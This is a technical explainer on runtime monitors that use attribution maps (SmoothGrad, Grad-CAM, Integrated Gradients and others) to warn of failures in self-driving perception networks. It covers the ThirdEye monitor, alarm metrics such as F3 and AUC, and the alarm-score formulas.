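# Attribution maps as an early warning of failure in deep learning systems

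## What an attribution-based monitor does

An attribution-based monitor is a program that checks a neural network during operation and raises an alarm when an output may be wrong or unsafe. It uses attribution maps, which many papers call attention maps, saliency maps or heatmaps. An attribution map is an array that gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of a camera image, a value for its influence on the network's output. Researchers mostly use these maps to explain or debug a network after the fact. A monitor computes them while the system runs, reduces each map to a number, and compares that number with the network's normal range.

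Such a program is needed because a deployed neural network returns an output for every input, including inputs for which it has no correct output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to a category. Its training dataset has no category for dogs, so when a dog crosses the road, the network assigns the dog's pixels to a wrong category.

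Checking outputs against the correct answers, called labels, would expose such errors, but in operation labels arrive late or never. For a self-driving car, for example, the first unambiguous label may be a crash. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that labels are often unavailable at runtime, so engineers rely on indirect signs such as changes in the incoming data.

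The network's own confidence is an unreliable substitute, because the score that many networks attach to each output can be high when the output is wrong. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, explain that a network extends the patterns it has learned to unfamiliar inputs, often with high confidence. *LM-X* (2026), which presents a robot-control model that also predicts its own uncertainty, similarly cautions that low predicted uncertainty has meaning only relative to the training data and does not guarantee a correct output. Some networks provide no confidence score at all. For example, a steering network may output only a single angle.

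Engineers add a runtime monitor, which watches a deployed model and warns when the model's output may be unsafe or wrong. The monitor learns what is normal from nominal conditions, which are those the model's training covered, such as dry roads in sunshine. An input unlike the training data, such as a foggy road for that model, is called out-of-distribution.

Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches, whether or not the inputs were unfamiliar. They object to the common practice of treating "out-of-distribution" and "wrong" as the same thing, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones produce errors. The best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is right on about 91% of test images, so it fails on roughly one in eleven images of the kind it trained on.

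### Three monitoring tasks

Papers on attribution-based monitoring use similar language for three rather different jobs.

One use of an attribution-based monitor is to catch a single wrong output. When a network classifies a medical scan, for example, the monitor uses only that scan, the output and the attribution map, and doesn't need to predict future failures. If it raises an alarm, the system sends the case to a human or withholds the answer.

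Another task for the monitor is to predict a system failure a few seconds before it happens. A car's steering network produces many outputs a second, and one bad angle usually does no harm because the next frame allows a correction. The car leaves the road when errors accumulate. The useful measure here is lead time, the interval between an alarm and the failure that follows.

Crashes on public roads show what happens when a warning comes too late. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD. Tesla had deployed a "degradation detection system" to recognise when conditions such as glare impaired the cameras. (NHTSA does not describe it as using attribution maps.) In the crashes the agency reviewed, this system either missed the poor visibility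 or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the time from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision whether to stay engaged, from detection to the driver's alert, and from alert to disengagement. Any delay before the alert leaves the driver less time to react. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a safety framework for robots, therefore recommends that designers set a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor.

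The monitor's remaining task is to detect slow decline in the model's performance over weeks or months. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. Either can make a model that worked well at launch less accurate. Retraining is usually the sensible response, so an alarm that comes a day late may still be useful.

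Accuracy checks react only after mistakes have piled up, and tests on the input data can miss a change that leaves each feature's own statistics the same. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) suggest that tracking attributions might reveal the problem sooner. Their example is software that detects attacks on mobile networks, and they offer the idea as a hypothesis for others to investigate. However, a fixed model's attribution map depends only on the input, so it won't change if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same.

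### One camera frame from map to fallback

Suppose a car has a lane-keeping network that trained on sunny roads. Its camera takes ten frames a second, and the network turns each frame into a steering angle. The car drives into fog. (The numbers below are invented.)

A camera frame arrives, and the network outputs a steering angle of three degrees to the left. The monitor computes an attribution map from the same frame and network, perhaps with SmoothGrad, which averages the output's gradients over noisy copies of the image. In sunshine, the map's high values run along the lane markings, but in this frame many of them lie on a row of trees and a patch of sky.

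The monitor now reduces the map to an alarm score, a number that is higher when the map is more suspicious. This frame scores 0.8, where sunny frames usually score about 0.3. A shadow or a passing lorry could raise the score of a single frame, so the monitor averages the scores over a window, here the ten frames of the last second, and gets 0.7. The developers set the threshold at 0.5 in advance because only 5% of windows from sunny driving exceeded it. Since 0.7 is above the threshold, the monitor issues a warning. This triggers a fallback, in which the car slows down and prompts the driver to take the wheel.

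Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor along these lines for a simulated car. Most of the chain, though, has nothing to do with attributions in particular. *Behavioural self-monitoring for autonomous earth observation agents* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that interpret satellite data, and leaves open where its suspicion comes from. At each time *t* some detection method supplies evidence *e*(*t*), and the monitor updates a memory *M*:

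*M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t* − 1), *e*(*t*))

The function *U* can keep the full history or only a summary, such as the average over ten frames. Depending on the result, the larger system keeps using the output, switches to another model or requests further assessment. In an attribution-based monitor, *e*(*t*) is a score from an attribution map, but a different signal could be used instead.

The fallback usually gets too little thought. Braking is a reasonable default for a car on an empty road, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or supporting a person. Slower movement or a controlled retreat may be safer. The same framework lists wrong thresholds and alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail.

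### The hypothesis

This kind of monitoring depends on the empirical claim that unusual attributions accompany or precede failure. Stocco and colleagues state their version of the claim as an intuition that "uncommon attention maps are associated with unexpected runtime conditions."

The reasoning behind the monitor is that if the network relies on lane markings whenever the car drives well, and then starts relying on trees, the rule it learned has probably stopped applying, even if the steering angle still looks normal. This inference can fail in two ways. The network may respond to odd parts of an unfamiliar road and still steer correctly, which causes a false alarm. Or it may respond to the lane markings as usual but steer wrongly, in which case the map looks normal and the monitor raises no alarm.

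Published work also casts doubt on the general idea. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) note that people often assume wrong predictions come with incongruous explanations. They cite work showing that explanations are often misleading and that adversarial perturbations (small, deliberate changes to an input) can easily distort them. Perin and colleagues add that an attacker can craft inputs that produce almost any attribution while the prediction stays the same. Fog isn't a deliberate attack, so these results do not refute a monitor for bad weather, but they do show that odd maps and errors are not necessarily linked.

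A monitor can help judge a single output if unusual maps tend to accompany wrong outputs. To help prevent a crash, the maps must become unusual beforehand, while there is still time to act. This needs separate evidence, because an experiment showing that unusual maps accompany wrong outputs provides little evidence that they appear early enough to prevent a crash.

### Monitors that read inputs and monitors that read the model

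SelfOracle, an earlier and simpler failure predictor for simulated cars, uses only the camera image and ignores the driving network. It relies on an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild images from normal driving. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the reconstruction error serves as the alarm score. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses SelfOracle to represent black-box monitors, which need no access to the driving network, and ThirdEye to represent white-box monitors.

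Stocco and colleagues argue that a black-box monitor cannot detect a defect in the driving network itself, because a badly trained network can leave the road on a sunny day, when every image looks ordinary. The monitor may also generalise differently from the network it is supposed to protect. For example, an autoencoder may rebuild a scene poorly even though the network can drive through it easily, or rebuild it well when the network cannot. The main argument for computing attribution maps is that they generally differ between steering networks, whereas an input-only monitor gives a frame the same score whichever network is driving.

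*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* warns that computing heatmaps at runtime adds a non-negligible overhead, and questions whether it is practical at all. Instead of using attribution maps, a monitor can read the network's internal activations or outputs directly. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single kind of monitor covers every risk. Input checks find obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones, checks on internal values often need a lot of computation, and output checks inherit the network's overconfidence.

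### How to measure whether the alarms are any good

Suppose a monitor runs on a recording of 1,000 windows, of which 200 come shortly before a failure and 800 are safe. It raises an alarm in 140 of the pre-failure windows and 60 of the safe ones.

- Precision is the share of alarms that precede a failure: 140 / (140 + 60) = 0.70.
- Recall is the share of pre-failure windows that get an alarm: 140 / 200 = 0.70.
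- The false alarm rate is the share of safe windows that get an alarm: 60 / 800 = 7.5%.

A false alarm rate that seems low can still produce many false alarms. At a 5% rate, a monitor that judges one window per second would produce about 180 false alarms in an hour of safe driving.

All these figures change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but also causes more false alarms during safe driving. AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, because it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pre-failure window scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A signal that separates the two perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a random signal has an AUC of about 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing signals, but an operator has to run the monitor at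 one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee that the chosen threshold is a good one.

Precision and recall are often combined into a single figure. Stocco and colleagues use the F3 score:

F3 = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*)

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. This is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has nine times the weight of precision, on the grounds that a missed failure costs far more than a false alarm. The effect is strong. A monitor with precision 1 and recall 0.2 scores about 0.22. Swap the two numbers and it scores about 0.71.

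That second monitor is worth a closer look, because nobody needs a neural network to build it. Let the alarm sound all the time. In the recording above, 20% of windows precede a failure, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and

F3 = (10 × 0.2 × 1) / (9 × 0.2 + 1) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

The monitor that caught 140 failures with 60 false alarms has an F3 of 0.70, slightly below the score of an alarm that sounds constantly. Drivers would prefer the monitor because its false alarm rate is 7.5% rather than 100%, but F3 does not count the safe windows in which it correctly stayed quiet. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, associate precision-recall analysis with tasks where such true negatives add no value. True negatives are valuable in a car because drivers learn to ignore constant alarms.

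The always-on score also depends on the share of windows that precede a failure. It is 0.91 if half of them do and 0.34 if 5% do. An F3 of 0.8 would be below the always-on score in the first case and well above it in the second, so a reported F3 needs the always-on score for the same data beside it.

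## How SmoothGrad and other methods compute the map

The monitor in the fog example needs an attribution map for every camera frame. Researchers have invented dozens of ways to compute one, most of which start from the gradient of the network's output. The choice of method determines what an alarm score can detect, how much the score fluctuates, and how many extra passes through the network each frame requires.

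### The raw gradient map

Let *f* be the network and *x* its input, a list of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. For a steering network, *f*(*x*) is the angle. For a classifier, it is the score of a single class, normally the class that the network predicts. The raw gradient map is the list of partial derivatives:

*M*(*x*) = (∂*f*/∂*x*₁, ∂*f*/∂*x*₂, …)

Each value is the rate at which the output changes as one input value rises. If a pixel's value in the map is 0.5 and positive angles point right, brightening the pixel by 0.1 turns the steering about 0.05 degrees further right. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces the whole map in one forward and one backward pass. A colour pixel has three values, which software usually merges into one. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) adds up their absolute values, whereas tf-keras-vis, the toolkit used to make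 ThirdEye's maps, keeps the largest.

Raw maps tend to look speckled, and they can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its gradient can jump where the input crosses from one region to the next. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explains that training rewards correct outputs but not smooth gradients. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) observed that the gradient fluctuates strongly even under noise too faint for people to see. Two consecutive frames can therefore look alike and produce almost the same steering angle but have different raw maps.

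### SmoothGrad step by step

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy is to average the fluctuations away:

1. Make *n* copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to every value in each copy.
2. Compute the raw gradient map of each noisy copy.
3. Average the *n* maps.

As a formula, with *ε*₁ to *ε*ₙ as the noise:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*M*(*x* + *ε*₁) + … + *M*(*x* + *ε*ₙ)]

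The method has two settings, the noise level and the number of samples *n*. Engineers usually state the noise level as a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, so 20% noise on an image with values from 0 to 255 means *σ* = 51. Smilkov and colleagues suggest 10% to 20% noise and saw little visible change above 50 samples. Stocco and colleagues used 20% noise and 20 samples for ThirdEye, citing Smilkov and colleagues for both values.

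Software defaults vary a good deal. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, from the research group behind SmoothGrad, uses 15% noise and 25 samples. *NoiseTunnel*, in Facebook's attribution library Captum, uses 5 samples and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the input's own units. Noise of that size is imperceptible on pixels that run from 0 to 255, but as large as the entire range on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An engineer who accepts the default without checking the scale may compute the map from inputs that are mostly noise.

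tf-keras-vis scales the noise to the range of pixel values in each image, which can affect monitoring. A foggy frame, with its washed-out greys, may have a narrower range than a sunny one and so get less noise and less smoothing. Part of the change in the foggy frame's map could then come from the attribution method's settings. Fixing *σ* in advance for all frames would avoid this.

Adding noise can also push pixels outside the valid input range. About half of the noisy copies of a white pixel are brighter than white unless the software clips them, and the network was not trained on such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the speckle that remains after averaging to these out-of-range copies. In its experiment, almost every SmoothGrad map contained such noise, which made up as much as about 12.6% of a map. Frames with many very dark or very bright pixels, such as night scenes or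 glare, should be affected most.

### The gradient of a smoothed model

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove what the average estimates. Define a smoothed model whose output at *x* is the average of *f* over all noisy versions of *x*:

*f*σ(*x*) = E[*f*(*x* + *ε*)]

The expected SmoothGrad map is the raw gradient map of this smoothed model, because averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the averaged output.

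This explains why the maps are more stable. Wang and colleagues showed that if the output of *f* never exceeds *F* in absolute value, the expected maps for two inputs differ by at most 2*F*/*σ*² times the distance between the inputs. Doubling *σ* cuts that limit to a quarter. They also attacked image classifiers with small perturbations designed to change the map but not the prediction. On most measures, SmoothGrad maps were more robust than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients (described below).

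The identity means that the map describes *f*σ, while the model steering the car is *f*. If the two models differ near the current frame, the map gives a monitor inaccurate information about the deployed one.

### A worked example

A function of one variable is enough to see the gains and losses. Take

*f*(*x*) = *x* + sin(50*x*)/50

This is a straight line with a tiny ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.02. Its gradient is

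*f*′(*x*) = 1 + cos(50*x*)

The gradient is 2 at *x* = 0 and 0 at *x* = π/50, only about 0.06 away. In a raw map, the input would appear very influential at the first point and irrelevant at the second, although the output barely changes between them.

SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 spreads the copies over several ripples, which multiplies the expected value of the cosine term by e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004. The expected SmoothGrad value at both points is therefore the slope of the underlying line, 1, to five decimal places.

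A real run averages a finite number of samples, so the result has some sampling error. The gradients of the noisy copies have a variance of about 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.71. The standard error is therefore about 0.16 (0.71/√20) with 20 samples, 0.10 with 50, and 0.05 with 200.

If the software draws fresh noise for each call, as tf-keras-vis does, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.22. Some of this variation carries over to any score computed from the map. Averaging over thousands of pixels removes only part of it, because all pixels share the same noisy copies and their errors can be correlated. Reusing one fixed set of noise vectors makes the map repeatable but not accurate. In this example, the errors at the two points would be equal and opposite, so one value would be, say, 1.16 and the other 0.84 every time.

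Smoothing also removes information. The line *g*(*x*) = *x* and the rippled function both have an expected SmoothGrad value of 1 everywhere, so that value can't be used to tell them apart. This is why smoothing helps a person reading a heatmap, but it may make the map less useful to a monitor. A network could well be rougher where its training data were sparse, and the roughness would then be a warning.

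Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, seem to contradict all this. They conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. Their analysis expands the SmoothGrad average into the raw gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives, and they find no separate smoothing term in it. The rippled function shows why none is needed. At *x* = 0 the series begins

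2 − 12.5 + 78.1 − …

and, after some wild swings, adds up to 1. The higher-order terms cancel the ripple between them, so the series is the smoothing, written out term by term. Seo and colleagues' algebra is compatible with the result of Wang and colleagues, but their verbal conclusion is misleading.

### Absolute values break the identity

The identity holds only if the average keeps the signs of the gradients, but much software drops them. By default, tf-keras-vis takes the absolute value of each noisy gradient before averaging. *BayesGrad* (2018), a paper on explaining graph networks, defines SmoothGrad as an average of gradient magnitudes.

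Averaging absolute values is sensible when the sign of a pixel's gradient may reveal little about whether the pixel matters. A lane marking, for example, may be light on dark asphalt or dark on pale concrete. But the absolute average measures a different quantity from the signed average. If the worked example keeps only the ripple, sin(50*x*)/50, without the line, the smoothed model is flat and the signed average is about 0, but the average of the absolute values is 2/π, or about 0.64. The absolute average therefore indicates a substantial influence, all of it from the ripple, where the signed average indicates no influence on a broad scale.

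The absolute version helps a monitor by keeping some of the roughness that the signed version discards, but it mixes that roughness with the ordinary slope in a single number. ThirdEye's maps use the absolute version unless Stocco and colleagues changed the default. The toolkit then rescales each map to a fixed range by default, which discards the map's overall strength, so a frame whose gradients are all ten times larger gets the same map.

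MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging, has an option that squares the gradients, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of samples. Because the division comes after the root, the values shrink as the number of samples grows, so a map from 100 samples is about half as strong as one from 25. A threshold set with one sample count would be wrong for another. Reproducing a monitor's scores therefore requires the code or the exact formula, not just a description such as "SmoothGrad, 20 samples".

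### VarGrad keeps the roughness

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of their gradients in place of the mean. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it, for each input value, as

VarGrad(*x*) = Var[*M*(*x* + *ε*)]

The variance is about 0.5 at both points for the rippled function and 0 for the plain line, so it distinguishes two functions that the mean could not. It does not depend on steepness. The lines *x* and 100*x* both have a VarGrad of 0 because neither gradient varies. Seo and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth functions, VarGrad depends on higher-order derivatives of the output and not on the gradient itself.

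A monitor can compute both the SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps from one set of noisy copies with almost no extra computation. SmoothGrad measures the broad slope and VarGrad measures the local roughness, which gives the monitor two separate signals. Variances are harder to estimate than means, though, and a VarGrad map from 20 samples will be unsteady too.

### Multiplying by the input

A gradient describes small changes, so it may miss a feature that has already had its full effect. This problem is called saturation. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, even though removing the feature would drop the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad barely helps, because with *σ* = 0.4 fewer than 1% of the noisy copies land on the slope, and the expected value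 of the averaged gradient is 0.006.

Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value:

Input×Gradient: *x*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

In a purely linear model, the product of gradient and input equals the feature's contribution to the output. In the saturated example it is 2 × 0 = 0, so the problem remains. Multiplying by the input also makes the map depend on brightness. A black pixel with value 0 always gets 0, however strongly the network would react to a change in it. At dusk the map can fade just because the image is darker, which is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to respond to changes in the network rather than in the light.

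Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline *b*, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from *b* to *x* and multiplies by the difference:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at (*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*)) d*α*

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0). In general, the attributions of all features add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, 50 by default in Captum's *Integrated Gradients*.

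The choice of baseline is the weak point of Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and blurred images among the common choices, and each can give a different map for the same prediction. For a steering network, it is hard to define a neutral image. A black frame is unlike anything in the training data, and the network might output four degrees left for it. Integrated Gradients would then explain why the output for the current frame differs from four degrees left, which is not a useful comparison for a driver. The maps also contain speckle. Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traces some of it to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight path from the baseline to the input.

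### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, applies small filters across the image and produces a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on of the last convolutional layer. It gives feature map *k* a weight equal to the average gradient of the output *y* over that map's *Z* positions:

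*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*u*, *v*), summed over all positions (*u*, *v*)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

Grad-CAM(*u*, *v*) = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*u*, *v*))

Finally, the software enlarges the result to the size of the image, but the map cannot show more detail than the layer has. In one of Katakam's experiments, the last layer of a standard network was only 2 × 2, which divides the image into four blocks.

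Grad-CAM can be applied to regression networks, which output a quantity such as an angle, although Stocco and colleagues chose SmoothGrad partly because they held that Grad-CAM could not. Grad-CAM's formula needs a single number *y* that the software can differentiate, and a steering angle is such a number. The difficulty is the final ReLU, which drops negative values. This is reasonable in a classifier, where negative values mark regions that count against the class, but in a steering network they mark regions that push the car left. If the car is turning left because the lane marking contributes −12 while a bush on the verge contributes +2, Grad-CAM deletes the marking and highlights the bush. An engineer can still use Grad-CAM for steering by taking absolute values instead, or by explaining −*y* whenever the car turns left.

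### SHAP and VisualBackProp

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, by treating features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added to the model, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one by one. For example, if a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output by 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.5.

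A network cannot run on only part of an input, so the method must fill in the missing features. It can take their values from reference data regardless of the features that are present, or draw values that are plausible given those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two options give the same result only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

Exact SHAP values are impractical to compute for more than a few features, because the number of possible feature orders grows factorially. Estimating them from a sample of orders takes roughly one forward pass per feature per order. With 25 orders, that is 300 fast passes for a table with 12 columns, but over a million passes per frame for ThirdEye's example image of 140 × 320 pixels. GradientSHAP is a faster approximation. It computes gradients at random points between the input and several baselines, multiplies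 each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and averages the results.

VisualBackProp, which Bojarski and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses feature maps instead of gradients. It averages the feature maps of each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, multiplies the two, and repeats this until it reaches the image. Regions that are active in all layers get high values in the final map. The method needs only one forward pass and a little extra arithmetic, and it works as well for networks that predict steering angles as for classifiers. However, the map ignores everything after the convolutional layers, so two networks that share those layers but steer in opposite directions would have identical maps.

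### What each method needs

Most of the pass counts below follow Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. Each count is for one input, and *n* is the number of noisy copies, steps or sampled orders.

| Method | Baseline | Convolutional layer | Class score | Steering angle | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | no | no | no | yes | *n* | *n* |
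| Input×Gradient | no | no | no | yes, but varies with brightness | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | no | no | yes, if a sensible baseline exists | *n* | *n* |
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | designed for one | yes, after a change to the ReLU step | 1 | 1, partial |
| SHAP by sampling | yes | no | no | yes, but too slow for raw pixels | *n* × number of features | 0 |
| GradientSHAP | yes, several | no | no | yes, if sensible baselines exist | *n* | *n* |
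| VisualBackProp | no | yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 |

A car that processes ten frames a second needs ten forward passes a second to steer. SmoothGrad with 20 samples per frame adds 200 forward and 200 backward passes a second. Processing the noisy copies of a frame in parallel saves time (50 samples took Katakam about nine times as long as one raw gradient), but the version of tf-keras-vis described here processes them one at a time.

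### Sensitivity is not confidence

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Stocco and colleagues call the numbers they derive from attribution maps "confidence scores", but a gradient doesn't measure how sure the network is or how likely it is to be right.

A simple modification shows the gap. Take a good steering network and add ten degrees to every output. For any given frame, its gradients are exactly what they were, since a constant has no slope. SmoothGrad and VarGrad don't change either. Nor do Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which work with differences between outputs, so the ten degrees cancel. The network is now badly wrong on every frame, and no method in the table can tell from a single frame. (The car would soon drift towards the verge, and the map might change then, because the camera would see something different.)

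High sensitivity can be a sign of competence, because a good network should respond strongly to the position of the lane marking on a sharp bend. A network can also fail while its sensitivity is low. In thick fog, it might output "straight ahead" whatever the pixel values are, so its gradient would be near zero even if the car were heading for a ditch.

Sensitivity affects errors caused by sensor noise. If each pixel carries independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the output's standard deviation is about *s* times the length of the gradient vector, so a network with steeper gradients passes more of the camera's noise on to the steering wheel. This relation doesn't cover errors that come from misreading the scene.

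In classifiers, the output layer can link the gradient to confidence. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, the gradient of the probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the difference between the raw scores. That factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided at *p* = 0.5, and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. All else being equal, the map is about 25 times fainter for the confident prediction than for the undecided one, so a monitor that uses the map's strength is partly measuring the softmax probability indirectly. tf-keras-vis' *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad* recommends replacing the softmax with a linear output before computing maps, which removes the factor. A steering network that outputs only an angle has no softmax, so it doesn't have this link.

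## Turning maps into a score and an alarm

An attribution map for ThirdEye's example image covers 44,800 pixels. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of reducing such a map to an alarm score: the map's average value, the change since the previous map, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the map.

In the formulas below, *M*ₜ is the map for frame *t*, *M*ₜ(*i*) is its value at position *i*, and *N* is the number of values in a map.

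### The average value

The simplest score is the mean of the map:

*A*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *M*ₜ(*i*)

Stocco and colleagues reason that the map's values are high and concentrated on the lane markings when a network drives well, and lower and more scattered before a failure. The average should therefore fall before a failure. But ThirdEye raises an alarm only when a score is above its threshold, so a falling average would never trigger one.

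The default rescaling in tf-keras-vis may explain why the score can work anyway. Suppose it sets the smallest value in each map to 0 and the largest to 1. A sunny map of 100 pixels, with ten pixels at 8 and the rest at 0, has an average of 0.8 before rescaling and 0.1 after it. In fog, 40 pixels are at 1 and the rest are at 0. The raw average halves to 0.4, but the rescaled average rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If ThirdEye kept the default, its average score measures how widely the high values spread rather than how strong they are, so it makes sense to raise an alarm when the score is high. The paper doesn't mention this setting, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

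A drawback of rescaling is that the brightest pixel sets the scale for all the others. If the sunny map gains one stray pixel with value 16, the ten lane pixels drop from 1 to 0.5. The rescaled average falls from 0.1 to 0.06, although the network relies on the lane markings as much as before.

With or without rescaling, the average doesn't depend on where the high values are. If they move from the lane markings to a row of trees without changing in size, the average stays the same. This is a serious gap, because a shift from road to background is the main warning sign in Stocco and colleagues' own example.

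A developer who doesn't know whether the average will rise or fall can set two thresholds, one for the highest 2.5% of normal scores and one for the lowest 2.5%. The total false alarm rate is still 5%, but each threshold is further from the middle of the normal range than a single threshold would be, so the monitor misses some smaller shifts.

### The change between consecutive maps

The second score assumes that an unsure network produces maps that change a lot from frame to frame. Stocco and colleagues print it as:

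*D*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [*M*ₜ(*i*) − *M*ₜ₋₁(*i*)]

This formula doesn't measure what they describe. The differences keep their signs, so increases in one place cancel decreases in another, and the sum simplifies to

*D*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − 1)

The printed score is therefore the difference between two averages. For example, a 2×2 map might have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, with the 1 moving to the bottom right corner in the next frame. Everything the network relied on has changed, but the signed score is (−1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0. With absolute differences, the score would be (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

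Averaging signed scores over a window makes the problem worse, because the intermediate maps cancel too. The mean of ten consecutive signed scores is one tenth of the difference between the last map's average and the average of the map just before the window, regardless of the values in the maps between them.

The same formula appears in Stocco and colleagues' conference slides and in a master's dissertation by ThirdEye's second author, Prazeres (2023), *ADS Testing with Attention*. However, the program probably computed something else. Stocco and colleagues write that their scores are strictly positive, and they fit a distribution that allows only positive values. Signed changes can't satisfy this. Over a lap that ends where it began, the rises and falls in the average roughly cancel, so window means would be negative about as often as positive. Absolute differences are the most natural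 candidate for what the program used:

*D*abs(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ |*M*ₜ(*i*) − *M*ₜ₋₁(*i*)|

The guide to ThirdEye's code, *ASE 2022* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), lists one script for the average and change scores and another for the autoencoder. The first script is the better source for reproducing the change score, because the printed formula would give a different and much weaker monitor.

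The absolute version does respond to movement within the map, but only while the movement lasts. If the high values jump from the lane to the trees and stay there, the score spikes for one frame and then returns to normal, even though the network is still relying on the trees. A network that steadily relies on the wrong thing gets a low score throughout. Harmless events can also raise the score. In a sharp bend, for example, lane markings sweep across the image and the map's high values move with them.

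SmoothGrad's sampling error also keeps the change score above zero, even for a parked car. Using more samples, or the same noise vectors for every frame, would lower this minimum. A higher frame rate would normally produce smaller changes from the same drive, because a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 1.3 metres between frames at ten frames a second but only 0.4 metres at thirty.

### The reconstruction error

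The third score applies SelfOracle's method to attribution maps instead of camera images. Stocco and colleagues train an autoencoder on maps from normal driving. If *R*ₜ is the rebuilt map, the score is the mean squared error:

*E*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ [*M*ₜ(*i*) − *R*ₜ(*i*)]²

ThirdEye uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the compressed codes. Each code has just two numbers, too few to describe a map in detail, so the autoencoder has to learn what normal maps have in common. It therefore does a poor job of rebuilding a map with high values in unusual places.

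This is the only one of the three scores that depends on where the high values are. It also stays high for as long as the map is unusual, whereas the change score drops back after the first frame. Prazeres describes a variant that predicts the current map from previous ones, such as the last three. That score would also be high for a map that looks normal by itself but doesn't follow from the earlier maps.

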